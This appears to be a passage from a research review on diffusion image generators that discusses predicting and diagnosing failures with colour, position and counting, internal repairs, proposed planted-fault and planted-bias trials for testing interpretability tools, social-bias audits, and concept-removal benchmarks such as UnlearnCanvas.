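Most of the accuracy at step 25 came from the estimated picture. Given the picture and the object's name but no attention map, the predictor stopped 75% of bad attempts and kept 91% of good ones. Adding the attention map, which comes from the generator's internals, raised these figures only slightly, to 77% and 93%. The map might help more at step 5, when the estimated picture is blurrier, but Betti and colleagues ran this comparison only at step 25.

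The cost formula also assumes that every seed has the same chance of success, which is often false. For prompts with four objects, Stable Diffusion drew all four in 27% to 31% of images, depending on the version. About 80% of these prompts succeeded at least once in 11 tries, but about 97% would have if every prompt had that chance on every seed. For the fifth that never succeeded, trying more seeds may be pointless, and a predictor is more useful if it shows when to change the prompt.

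Betti and colleagues also added a module that predicts where each object's centre will be and restarts generation if a requested relation looks wrong. Their system can therefore handle a missing sphere or a misplaced cube, but not swapped colours.

Two other predictors forecast a general quality score. In *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Guo, Wei and Jing (2026) trained small networks on activations from a fifth of the way through generation, mainly to predict the score from ImageReward, a model that rates images according to human preferences. For each caption, they began generating images from five seeds, then finished only the one with the best predicted score. On FLUX.1-dev, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.92 to 1.79.

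This took 64% less denoising than finishing all five images. But the 0.92 is the average of the five, which is what a user would expect from generating one image, and the method takes 1.8 times as much denoising as generating one. Guo and colleagues don't compare the method with finishing all five and keeping the best, which would show how much quality is lost by deciding early.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Probe*, predicted images' ImageReward scores from attention maps at step 5 of 25. On SDXL, FLUX and Qwen-Image, a random image from the better half received a higher prediction than a random image from the worse half 84% to 88% of the time. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the team selected test images to cover a wide range of quality.

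The benefit to users is hard to estimate from these two papers. In Cui and colleagues' test on FLUX, choosing among ten seeds raised the average ImageReward by only 0.04 and increased the time for a single image from 15 seconds to 43. Guo and colleagues' results also vary. Choosing among five seeds had given a score of 1.79, but in a second experiment on FLUX.1-dev, choosing among ten gave a score of about 1.36.

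Neither paper tests the kind of prediction needed here. An attractive picture with the cube on the wrong side could still score well on ImageReward. A better test would collect separate forecasts of whether both objects will be present, whether their colours will be right, and whether their positions will be right, then compare these with a vision-language model's forecasts from the estimated picture.

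Some failures may be predictable from the text alone. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, measured how well a simple model could reconstruct the vector of a full prompt, such as "a studio photo of a blue pizza", from separate vectors for the colour, the object and the context:

$$R=\frac{\lVert h-\hat h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert+\varepsilon}$$

Here $h$ is the real vector, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\varepsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. The reconstruction was fitted on common combinations, so a large error suggests that the encoder represents the prompt as more than the sum of its parts. In 89% of comparisons, an index based mainly on this error was higher for a prompt whose image had the wrong attribute than for one whose image was right. Part of that success comes from distinguishing rare combinations from common ones, which a simple count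 of word frequencies also did fairly well.

*TIE* (2026) uses two signals from the CLIP text encoder, one to warn of missing objects and the other to measure how strongly attributes attach to objects. Signals like these could show which prompts need rewriting, but they can't show which seed will fail, because the text is the same for every seed.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

A diagnosis should predict what will fix the failure. "The attention map for 'sphere' is blurry" describes a symptom. Cui and colleagues found such maps when an object was missing, and for colour words when the colour was wrong. But the blurry map could be a result of the sphere not forming, rather than the cause.

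The study closest to the running example is *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* by Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), who trained small generators from scratch to draw two shapes, one red and one blue, in one of eight spatial relations. In one version, each token had a fixed random vector, which contained no information about the rest of the prompt. In that version, one attention head used the relation words to mark where the first shape should go, and a later head used the mark to place it. Disabling the first head's attention to the relation words lowered position accuracy from 67% to 33%, while disabling other heads made little difference.

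In the version with a T5 text encoder, by contrast, hiding the relation words hardly affected the accuracy of positions, but hiding the second shape's name cut it by 50%, because T5 had already mixed the relation into that word's vector. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the "lower left" component from the vector for "square" and added "lower right", the objects moved to match and kept their shapes and colours.

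This diagnosis explains why adding "the" before the second object in prompts such as "red square left of blue circle" lowered the T5 model's position accuracy from 61% to 40%, while colours stayed on the right shapes. The model with random vectors was unaffected. According to Wang and colleagues, the extra word shifts the vector for the second shape, and the generator responds as if the prompt specified a different relation. Averaged over all eight relations, the first object ended up 35 pixels to the left of the second in an image 128 pixels wide, when the average should have been near zero. A generator with this fault might get "a red cube left of the blue sphere" right only because it tends to put the first object on the left.

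It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary generators. Wang and colleagues' models were limited to three shapes and two colours. They also tried the same tools on PixArt-Sigma, a full-size generator, which could draw relations with some success for only 8 of 30 pairs of objects. In that model, the relation words mattered as well as the objects' names.

An older study shows the danger of diagnosing from attention maps. *Trade-offs in Fine-tuned Diffusion Models Between Accuracy and Interpretability* (Dombrowski, Reynaud and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on about 160,000 chest X-rays and their reports. Training the text encoder along with the generator gave better images than keeping the encoder frozen, but the attention maps for disease names then hardly matched the regions radiologists had marked. The maps scored 54% on a measure where chance is 50%, compared with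 79% for the frozen encoder.

Dombrowski and colleagues concluded that the model with the better images had not learned what the diseases look like and relied on accidental associations. They may be right, but the maps can't establish this. Training a text encoder can move information about a disease into other tokens, and the maps left out the end-of-text and padding tokens. Li and colleagues later found that formatting markers carry part of an object's identity in Qwen-Image, so this is a real possibility. A causal test would change "left" to "right" in a report about fluid around one lung, keep the same noise, and check whether only the fluid moved.

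### What circuit tracing found

Mazur and colleagues used their circuit graphs to trace several failures in FLUX.1 to particular features. In this exploratory search, they inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and kept the graphs that suggested a hypothesis they could test by changing features. For ten of the experiments, people labelled pairs of images without knowing which intervention had produced them. Three people labelled each image in five of these experiments, and one person did so in the other five.

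To study positions, they used prompts such as "a red house on the left, a blue car on the right". The graph for a "red" image feature contained a text feature for "left" when the prompt placed the red object on the left, and one for "right" when it placed the object on the right. Weakening "left" and strengthening "right" moved the red object to the right half of the picture in 85% of images. Weakening "left" alone at the same strength moved it in 39%.

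The usable range of strengths was narrow. At about a third of the strength that worked, almost nothing changed, and at three times that strength, 59 of 80 images were unrecognisable.

Colours that spread to the wrong object were harder to explain. For "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph for the cup's blue colour contained weak contributions from "red" features. If these features cause the error, strengthening them should turn the cup red. Strengthening them across 16 similar prompts turned the blue object red in 25% of images, but turned the surroundings red in 62.5%. The features clearly affect colour, but they have only limited control over the blue object's colour.

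Both experiments produce an error on purpose. This is a reasonable way to test a cause, but it doesn't show that reversing the intervention would repair naturally occurring errors. To test that, Mazur and colleagues would also need images in which the generator had already put the house on the wrong side or made the cup red.

The graphs are also incomplete. For image features, earlier features account for 46% of the signal on average after pruning, and error terms for another 30%. A cause of swapped colours could be in those error terms, or in the attention weights, which the method holds fixed.

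### Repairing the image

A repair that fixes 20 of 30 incorrect images but ruins 10 of 70 correct ones would raise the success rate from 70% to 80%. Reporting only the 20 fixes would hide the 10 ruined images. Applying the repair only when a predictor flags a likely failure could avoid some of this damage.

Mazur and colleagues' best repair experiment concerns strong colour defaults. For example, FLUX tends to draw a red sign when the prompt asks for "a white stop sign". They suppressed a "red" image feature together with three text features, and compared several ways of choosing the text features. Each row covers eight prompts with 30 seeds each, and all figures are percentages of images.

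| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| "Red" image feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Plus the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Plus the three most often active together with "red" | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Plus three chosen from the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

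The graph more than doubled the success rate, but its lead of 5.4 points over features that are often active together with "red" could be due to chance. Its clearer advantage was destroying fewer objects. The prompt "a blue strawberry on a white plate" accounts for 30 of the 33 destroyed objects. Mazur and colleagues suggest that red is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable.

The comparison used only eight prompts, so one more case like the strawberry could change the result. One person also supplied all the labels. When a vision-language model labelled the same images, the gap in destroyed objects shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5. The graph's features did better on two other generators, where only the vision-language model labelled the images. On FLUX.1-dev, they produced the requested colour in 82% of the images that had shown the default colour, compared with 63% for the features often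 active together with "red".

The table doesn't compare the repair with rewriting the prompt, using an image editor or simply retrying. For the three prompts Mazur and colleagues used to develop the repair, one unaltered image in six already had the right colour. FLUX.1-schnell needs only four steps per image, so generating a dozen and keeping a good one would often be easier than tracing a circuit. The repair is more valuable for prompts that fail on every seed, provided the same features work for many such prompts.

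A similar objection applies to negation. For prompts like "a room without a cat", strengthening the features for emptiness raised the share of images without a cat from 8.75% to 12.5%. Suppressing the cat features removed the cat every time, but a user could just delete "without a cat" from the prompt.

The part of a model where a failure is easiest to detect may be a poor place to repair it. Wu and Summa trained adapters to make the text vectors of unusual prompts more like those of common ones. The vectors improved by Wu and Summa's own measure, but the colours got worse on six test prompts. Changing attention inside the generator instead raised the share of the object's pixels with the right colour by 2.7 percentage points. Within the generator, attention in the deep layers of the U-Net's first half best separated common from unusual prompts, but strengthening attention to the colour word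 helped most, on average, in the second half. The improvements are small, and the scoring checks colour inside a fixed region without confirming that the object is there.

The best repair also depends on the text encoder. *CCG Diffusion* combines changes to attention with a prefix that states in words where each object goes. When the researchers removed each part in turn, the attention changes tended to matter more on Stable Diffusion and the prefix more on Sana. For colour, the prefix helped Stable Diffusion only about a third as much as it helped Sana. The paper attributes this to Sana's text encoder, a language model that can represent such instructions well, which Stable Diffusion's encoder, CLIP, can't. If so, swapped colours in the two generators may have different causes, and a diagnosis made on one may not apply to the other.

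Repairs can also start from a finished image. The method in *Color Bind* (2025) edits the image using two losses, one that ties each colour to the right object and one that pushes the object towards that colour. It locates the objects using a version of the prompt without colours. For a red cube and a blue sphere, this separates locating the cube and sphere from assigning their colours.

### Counting errors have more than one proposed cause

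Prompt rewriting may do little to fix counting errors, so internal repairs have a better chance of outperforming it on them. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (2025) asked generators for between one and 15 objects and had people count the objects in the images. All the generators did badly, although newer ones may do better.

Mazur and colleagues suspected that FLUX represents the number five too vaguely, since a prompt for five apples also activated features for two, three, four, six, seven and eight. But strengthening the feature for "five" made the count less accurate, raising the average from 5.31 to 6.44 on prompts for five objects. Strengthening "three" instead gave an average of 4.33, and strengthening "seven" gave 8.05. The features can therefore raise or lower the number of objects, but they don't control the exact number.

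*Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes miscounts to the starting noise, which it argues can easily override the number in the prompt. If so, the same seed should give similar counts for "three apples" and "five apples". If the number is vague instead, counts should follow the prompt on average but scatter around the requested value. Running many seeds with both prompts would help separate the two explanations, though both could be partly true.

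Some repairs work without establishing what caused the failure. In *CountSteer*, Boo, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that internal signals differ consistently between images with right and wrong counts. Steering the cross-attention activations improved counting accuracy by about 4% without reducing image quality. *ATHENA* (2026) combines prediction with repair by assessing the count early in generation and adapting the steering to it.

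### A planted-fault trial

The cause of a natural failure is rarely known, so it's hard to tell whether a diagnosis is right. Planting faults solves this problem. The following trial is a proposal.

Researchers would fine-tune copies of a generator to fail under specific conditions, for example:

| Planted fault | When it appears | Tempting wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the sphere | only when the prompt also contains a cube | the generator can't draw spheres |
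| Swaps red and blue | only when the red object comes first | the generator ignores colour words |
| Reverses left and right | only when the prompt contains "the" | the generator ignores relations |

Other copies would have no planted fault. The researchers should fine-tune these too, on correctly captioned images, so that investigators can't identify the faulty copies by general signs of retraining. Before the trial, the researchers would confirm that each fault appears reliably under its condition and rarely otherwise. They could also restrict training to a few layers, so that they know where the change is.

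All investigators could write prompts, generate images and use the same AI assistant. One group would have only these, a second would also have the explanation tool, and a third would have a sham version of the tool that displays maps or features from a different copy of the model. If the sham helps as much as the real tool, the benefit comes from something other than the explanation, such as extra encouragement to look closely.

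Existing user research doesn't answer this question. Cui and colleagues report that their predictor agreed with people's preferences about 74% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure whether the predictor helps anyone. They also describe PromptCharm, a 2024 tool that shows people attention maps as they revise prompts. A study of such a tool could easily include a sham condition that shows people convincing maps from the wrong image.

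Investigators would choose the type of fault from a fixed list that includes "no fault", then state the condition under which it appears. The main score would be the share of faulty copies diagnosed correctly minus the share of sound copies wrongly called faulty. An investigator who diagnoses 80% of the faults but raises false alarms on 50% of the sound copies would score 30 points, while one who diagnoses 60% with false alarms on 10% would score 50. In a second stage, investigators would try to repair the fault, and a judge would use new prompts to check whether the repair worked and whether it introduced new failures.

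If the tool raised the share of correct diagnoses from 40% to 60%, detecting the improvement would again take about 95 independent cases per group. Thirty-two investigators per group, each examining six faulty copies, would provide the equivalent of 96 if the correlation between one person's diagnoses were 0.2. The copies should also contain many different faults, since a tool might help only with swapped colours. AI agents could act as investigators in a much larger trial, but the results might not hold for people.

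Time limits should include the time the tool takes to run. Tracing one of Mazur and colleagues' circuits takes 40 minutes, so an investigator with two hours and one processor could trace three. Someone in the group without the tool could use the same time and processor to generate a large set of test images, which might be enough to find that the colours swap only when the red object comes first.

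## Testing explanations in bias audits

Researchers can audit a generator for social bias without looking inside it. They generate many images from prompts that leave gender or race open, such as "a photo of a nurse", label the people in the images, and compare each group's share with a stated reference. Gupta and Brown (2026) did this in *Newer Is Not Fairer* for 20 occupations and four versions of Stable Diffusion. They wrote five prompts per occupation and generated 20 images per prompt with each version, or 8,000 images in all. An automatic face classifier labelled 76.4% of the people as men. That share rose from 77.0% in the oldest version to 81.0% in SDXL, then fell to 70.1% in SD 3 Medium.

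An audit like this needs only the pictures, so it also works on commercial systems with secret weights. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 images with Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 from prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of the people looked white, but Gemini drew mostly women and GPT mostly men. The method is also practical to repeat on many generators, as *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) demonstrates. An audit of a model's internals is therefore useful only if it finds biases that auditing the pictures misses, locates their source, or leads to better repairs.

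### Choosing a reference

Suppose a generator draws women in 87% of its pictures of nurses. That matches the US workforce but is 37 percentage points above an equal share. No measurement can settle which reference is right. Someone making a careers brochure may want equal shares, while someone illustrating a report on hospital staffing may want the workforce's proportions. Comparing the images with the training data shows whether the generator exaggerated an imbalance in that data, but a generator that accurately reproduces skewed data can pass this test. *BiasMap* (Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that made this comparison using training captions.

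An audit that compares images with the workforce must also decide which workers to count. In the US figures that Gupta and Brown used, about 29% of janitors and 89% of housekeeping cleaners are women. The generators drew women in 8% to 20% of the images of a "cleaner", which is 9 to 21 percentage points too few if the word means a janitor, and 69 to 81 too few if it means a housekeeper. The choice of country matters too, and *BAFIS* (2026) compares images from German prompts with German employment statistics. For most groups of occupations, the German prompts produced less gender bias than the English ones, but bias in ethnicity was stronger.

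An average over occupations can hide errors because a surplus of women in one occupation can cancel a shortage in another. On average, Gupta and Brown found 27.1 points too few women in the oldest version's images, relative to the workforce, and 20.4 too few in SD 3 Medium's. The workforce in their 20 occupations averages about 50% women, so a generator that drew every occupation half female would score almost perfectly, despite being 37 points off for nurses and 46 for construction workers. Averaging the size of each gap, whatever its direction, avoids this problem. When Gupta and Brown did this with equal shares of men and women as the reference, SD 3 Medium (29.1 points) was no better than the oldest version (28.9).

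Chance variation in small samples can also be mistaken for a finding. Gupta and Brown conclude that newer versions are more sensitive to wording, because the standard deviation of the share of men across the five wordings rose from 9.6 to 13.3 points. With 20 independent images per wording, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points if half the people were men, and about 7 if 90% were. Part of the rise may have occurred because SD 3 Medium drew some occupations closer to an even split.

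### Correcting the labels

The labels record how a person looks to a classifier or an annotator. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* that the people in generated images are fictional and have no social identity. An audit can therefore report only how many of them look like women to the classifier or annotator.

Classifiers also make mistakes about appearance. Suppose one recognises 95% of the people whom human judges see as women (its sensitivity) and correctly labels 90% of the others (its specificity). If the true share of women by the human standard is $\pi$, the observed share is

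$$q=0.95\,\pi+0.10\,(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ with an observed share of 20% gives

$$\pi=\frac{q+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}=\frac{0.20+0.90-1}{0.95+0.90-1}\approx0.118$$

The true share of women is about 11.8%. In 1,000 images, the classifier would correctly label 112 of the 118 women and mislabel 88 men as women, so nearly half of the people it labeled as women would be men.

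The correction depends on accurate error rates. The true share would be 6.3% with a specificity of 0.85 and 16.7% with a specificity of 0.95. Gupta and Brown checked their classifier on 50 images, and it agreed with the one reviewer on 48. The 95% interval for that agreement rate is about 87% to 99%, and a single agreement rate doesn't separate the two kinds of error. Auditors should measure both error rates, preferably for each occupation, because a classifier may mistake a woman in a firefighter's helmet for a man more often than a woman at a library desk.

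### Reducing bias from the inside

DiffLens, by Shi and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to use interpretability to reduce social bias. They trained an SAE on activations from the bottleneck of a U-Net, and a small classifier to predict gender, age or race from the same activations. They then used gradients to find the SAE features that contributed most to the classifier's predictions, and kept 30. To balance the groups across images, they picked a group at random for each batch and multiplied that group's features by a fixed factor, such as 1.4 or 1.5 for gender.

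Only one of their two generators takes prompts. The other, P2, produces celebrity-style portraits without any instruction, so its results say nothing about how a prompt leads to a bias. For the prompted generator, Stable Diffusion, they made 500 images for each of four occupations: doctor, firefighter, nurse and receptionist. Their bias score is the distance between the observed shares and equal shares:

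$$\mathrm{FD}=\lVert \bar p-p\rVert_2$$

With 90% men and 10% women, for example, the score is $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.4^2}\approx0.57$. The table gives the average over the four occupations, and lower is better.

| Method on Stable Diffusion | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Latent Editing (learned direction) | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 |
| H-Distribution (guidance by a classifier) | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
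| Latent Direction (learned direction) | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |

DiffLens is the only method that did well on both gender and age, but two others did much better on race. The evidence on side effects is mixed. On gender, fine-tuned images stayed closer to the originals than DiffLens images did, with a CLIP similarity of 0.878 compared with 0.850. DiffLens had the better FID, 113 compared with 161, but Shi and colleagues computed it against a collection of real portraits, so making the generated people more varied could improve the score without making any single picture better.

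The comparison also lacks the simplest baseline, adding "male" or "female" to the prompt at random. Shi and colleagues mention prompt methods but exclude them because they don't work on generators without prompts. That is a fair reason to exclude them for P2, but not for Stable Diffusion, which takes prompts.

Shi and colleagues used only P2 to test whether the SAE itself was useful. Raw neurons chosen by the same gradient method left a gender score of 0.072, compared with 0.002 for SAE features, and changed the images more. This suggests that the features helped, but Latent Editing, which shifts the whole activation along one direction, reached 0.003 with almost the same similarity to the original images (0.947 against 0.948). The paper shows examples in which Latent Editing distorted faces, but judging by the scores, there is little reason to prefer sparse features for this task.

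*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2025) independently tested DiffLens on a broader set of occupation prompts, with less favourable results. DiffLens reduced the average share of men from 53% to 31%, while a fine-tuned version of the generator stayed at 49%. The DiffLens settings that balanced four occupations overcorrected on the larger set.

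### Finding biases that nobody listed

Shi and colleagues chose gender, age and race in advance, but when they looked through the selected features by hand, they also found some they hadn't asked for, such as a side pose that often appeared with older men. Such a discovery could justify an internal audit, because an output-only auditor could also count side poses but would first have to think of doing so.

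Several output-only methods use a language model to propose the biases to test for. In *TIBET* (2023), the model lists ways the images for a prompt might be biased and writes an altered prompt for each. TIBET then automatically compares the images from the original and altered prompts. *OpenBias* (D'Incà and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose biases from a set of captions and a question-answering model to measure them in the images. Its results agreed with human judgement and with methods that use fixed lists of biases. A follow-up, *GradBias* (2024), also estimates how much each word in the prompt influences the bias. All three can miss associations that the language model doesn't propose.

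More recent methods also search for prompts that reveal bias. *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write variations of a prompt that fill in what it leaves open. CLIP then compares every variation with every generated image. The prompt counts as biased if some variations have no matching image, or some images match no variation. The program keeps the most biased prompts and repeats the process with altered versions of them. For "a photo of a nurse", this kind of comparison shows the expected surplus of women, but also that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew mostly greyscale pictures and FLUX.1-schnell often added face masks.

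The variations serve as the reference here, so the language model's output determines what counts as a plausible nurse, rather than an explicit choice by the auditor. Cohen and colleagues checked their score against US occupational statistics and found a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.68 for an earlier method. The variations in this check named gender and race, so the result doesn't show how well the score detects biases that nobody listed.

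Plitsis and colleagues search in a similar way but use the generator's internals. A language model writes a prompt one token at a time, and a small classifier reads Stable Diffusion's activations to predict whether the image will show, say, a woman. The search favours continuations that are natural and make that prediction more likely:

$$\log P(s)+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(a\mid s,\text{noise}_i)\Big)$$

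Here $s$ is the prompt, $a$ the attribute, $K$ the number of images used for the estimate, and $\lambda$ the weight of the classifier. The search found wordings that few auditors would think to try. For example, adding "focusing intently" to the description of an artist raised the share of men from 58% to 79%.

The main baseline was the same language model, told to write neutral-sounding prompts that would subtly favour one group. Its prompts produced 85% men when the target was men and 46% women when the target was women. The guided search reached 91% and 66%. The gain for men could be due to chance, but the gain for women is too large for that. With DiffLens switched on, the search also found prompts that produced 67% men, compared with 46% for the unguided language model.

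These results show that feedback from the generator helps, but they don't show that it has to come from the generator's activations. The baselines don't include a search guided by labels on the finished images, which would use the same information about each prompt. The prompts also need careful screening. Plitsis and colleagues used a language model to remove prompts that revealed the gender, yet one of their published examples describes a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being".

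### Locating a bias

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that balanced images can hide a bias that remains inside the generator. They make attention maps for two words, such as "female" and "doctor", keep the positions with the most attention in each, and divide the area the maps share by the total area they cover. They interpret a large overlap as a sign that the generator associates the two concepts.

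But we should expect overlap in any correct picture of a female doctor, since the woman and the doctor are the same person. A generator that drew women in half of its pictures of doctors could have high overlap in all of them. Even two unrelated maps that each keep the top 20% of positions would overlap by about $0.04/0.36$, or 11%, on average. And as with the other attention maps, a word that isn't in the prompt can't have caused anything in the picture.

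DiffLens doesn't locate the source of a bias either, because Shi and colleagues worked only at the bottleneck. They showed that gender can be changed there, but the bias may enter earlier, for instance in the text encoder's vector for "nurse". Researchers could investigate this by tracing a "female" image feature for the prompt "a nurse" back to its sources, as Mazur and colleagues did for FLUX's red stop signs. They could then check whether suppressing those sources changes the share of women in images generated from many seeds.

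### Audits with a known answer

Nobody has a complete list of a model's natural biases to check an audit against, but planting a bias provides at least one right answer. In an early example, *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) compared four generators with versions they had deliberately biased.

Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, planted 17 associations involving attributes such as gender, race, hats, tattoos and a brand of T-shirt. In one, prompts with both "president" and "writing" produced a bald man in a red tie. Each training set had 400 images that showed the planted attribute but whose captions didn't mention it, and 800 ordinary images for prompts with only one of the two trigger words. A vision-language model then looked for attributes that appeared suspiciously often. It identified 68.1% of the planted biases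 from three images, 78.6% from five and 91.6% from ten. OpenBias scored 31.1%, averaged over the only two categories in which Cai and colleagues could score it.

This is strong evidence that outputs alone can reveal an unlisted bias, but only under easy conditions. The vision-language model was given images from prompts that already contained the trigger words, and people had removed ambiguous images. All but one of the associations appeared in more than 80% of images. The method ignores any attribute that isn't at least 60 percentage points more common than expected, so it would miss weaker associations. Cai and colleagues don't report false alarms on unmodified generators, and they didn't compare their detector with an internal one.

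The test proposed here would fill these gaps. Researchers would fine-tune copies of a generator so that, for example, librarians often wear green scarves. An accessory is a good start because the generator is unlikely to already link one strongly to an occupation, and a judge can recognise a scarf without guessing at anyone's identity. In different copies, the scarf would appear on 10%, 25%, 50% or 90% of librarians, compared with perhaps 2% of other people. Researchers would confirm these rates on a large set of images before the trial. Other copies would use different occupations and accessories, and some would get the same amount of training without any planted link.

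The weak associations matter most, because finding them by counting takes many samples. The table gives the sample sizes needed to compare librarians with other people, using the earlier formula with 80% power. The last column uses a stricter threshold to allow for searching 5,000 pairs (100 occupations and 50 accessories). The smallest numbers are rough, since the formula is inaccurate for small samples.

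| Librarians with a scarf | Images per group, one suspected pair | Images per group, 5,000 possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 135 | about 470 |
| 25% | 31 | about 110 |
| 50% | 10 | about 33 |

At the 10% level, searching all 100 occupations would take about 47,000 images. An internal audit might need fewer, because a scarf feature could be slightly active on most images of librarians, even those without a scarf. Each image would then provide more evidence than just whether a scarf appears. This is a guess, but the trial would test it.

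The image count has to include the images used to build the tool. Shi and colleagues generated 100,000 images to train their SAE for Stable Diffusion. With the same number, an auditor who looks only at outputs could examine 1,000 images for each of the 100 occupations. An SAE would reduce the number of images needed only if auditors could reuse it, for example on many fine-tuned copies of one generator. The trial should check whether the SAE still works on copies it wasn't trained on.

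One team of auditors would use only images and an AI assistant, and could search for prompts freely, as Cohen and colleagues do. A second team would also have the internal tool, and a third would have a sham version of it, as in the planted-fault trial described earlier. Each team would report associations in order of confidence. The scores would be the share of planted links found at each strength, the number of false alarms per copy, and the number of images generated before the first correct report. Teams will also find the generator's natural biases, so a reported link that wasn't planted should count as a false alarm only if a large new set of images fails to confirm it.

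A second round should plant a social bias, for example by reducing the share of women in images of an occupation from about half to 30% or 10%. A tool that finds scarves could still fail on gender, because gender affects hair, clothing, pose and much else, so it may involve many features, while a scarf involves one or two.

### Repairs that respect the request

After finding an association, each team would try to remove it. A repair that erases green scarves altogether would look perfect on the prompt "a librarian", so the test needs prompts that state the attribute:

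| Prompt | Result of a good repair |
|---|---|
| "a librarian" | scarves become as rare as on other people |
| "a librarian wearing a green scarf" | the scarf appears as often as before the repair |
| "a gardener wearing a green scarf" | the scarf appears as often as before the repair |
| "a librarian without a scarf" | scarves appear no more often than before the repair |

For social biases, the corresponding prompts are "a nurse", "a male nurse" and "a female nurse". Some prompts should imply the attribute without naming it. For example, "a firefighter with a thick beard" usually implies a man. Dai and colleagues found that generators often fail to follow prompts that go against a strong default, so researchers should run every prompt before and after the repair to avoid blaming it for failures that were already there.

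DiffLens in particular needs this test because it picks a group at random, so it would push about half of the batches for "a male nurse" towards women. This might have little effect, because the method multiplies features, and a "female" feature at zero would stay at zero. Shi and colleagues also describe a version that adds a fixed amount, which would activate the feature regardless of the prompt. None of their four Stable Diffusion test prompts specifies a gender, so their results don't show whether either version overrides a gender the user asked for.

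Prompt rewriting avoids much of the problem. A language model can check whether the prompt already specifies a gender and add one only if it doesn't. It can also match any reference proportion, for example by adding "female" to 87% of the nurse prompts. To be more useful, an internal repair would have to work better on prompts where the added word has no effect, or change less of the rest of the picture. If a vision-language model judges this comparison, its judgments would need careful checking. In Cai and colleagues' results, after a rival method was used to try to remove a planted racial bias, two vision-language models still detected the bias in at least 95% of the images, and a third detected it in 1.7%.

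## Testing explanations by removing a concept

Removing a concept from a generator is a stricter test of an explanation than adding it to one picture. A feature can add watercolour to a picture even if other parts of the network can also produce that style, but in that case the style will keep appearing when the feature is suppressed. Successful removal has to work across many prompts and seeds, and the generator must still be able to produce similar styles.

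Even a small failure rate matters when someone generates many images. If a method for removing watercolours fails on 2% of images, independently each time, someone who generates 50 images has a $1-0.98^{50}$ chance, or about 64%, of getting at least one watercolour.

### UnlearnCanvas

Most of the experiments below use *UnlearnCanvas*, a benchmark by Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024). They took 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object, such as dogs, trees and sandwiches, and used photo-editing software to redraw each photograph in 60 painting styles. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the redrawn images and trained classifiers to recognise the styles and objects. The style classifier was right for 98% of the fine-tuned generator's images. It was right only about half the time when they used a collection of real paintings instead of the redrawn photographs.

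The benchmark has three main scores. When a method removes a style, they are:

- **Removal:** the share of images prompted with the removed style that the classifier does not recognise as that style.
- **Retention in the same domain:** the classifier's accuracy on images prompted with the other styles.
- **Retention across domains:** the classifier's accuracy at recognising objects.

When a method removes an object, styles and objects swap roles.

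A ruined picture counts as a successful removal if the classifier no longer detects the concept in it. ESD, one of the nine methods that Zhang and colleagues compared, fine-tunes the generator to steer away from the concept. After ESD removed an object, the classifier mostly labelled the images "sea" or "trees", because they looked like waves and contained no clear object. This is another reason to score ruined pictures separately.

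Narrow targets are harder to remove cleanly. When Zhang and colleagues tried to remove only a particular combination of object and style, such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh, ESD succeeded on 91% of images. But the generator then drew other objects in the same style correctly only 5% of the time, and the same object in other styles 15% of the time. They also found that every method became much less reliable when they reworded the prompts.

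### Damage that an average hides

Suppose two methods each remove watercolour from a generator that can produce 50 styles. The figures below are invented and show the percentage of images for which the judge answers yes. Gouache is a paint similar to watercolour but opaque.

| Prompt | Question for the judge | Before | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a cat in watercolour style" | Is it a watercolour? | 98 | 4 | 4 |
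| "a cat in gouache style" | Is it gouache? | 97 | 15 | 95 |
| "a cat in mosaic style" | Is it a mosaic? | 97 | 97 | 95 |
| "a cat in watercolour style" | Is there a cat? | 99 | 98 | 98 |

Suppose method A leaves gouache at 15% and the other 48 styles at 97%. Its average retention is $(48\times97+15)/49$, or 95.3%. Method B keeps all 49 styles at 95%, so its average is 95.0%. A has a slightly higher average, even though it has nearly destroyed gouache. Researchers should report the lowest retention for any single concept next to the average.

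The usual scores don't do this. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers typically use a classifier to check for the removed concept, then measure general image quality and how well the images match their prompts. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) concludes that existing removal techniques don't adequately preserve the quality of what remains. In one example from *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing "red car" damaged "red bus", while erasing "car" left "red car" intact. Prompts for the removed concept should therefore include more specific versions of it.

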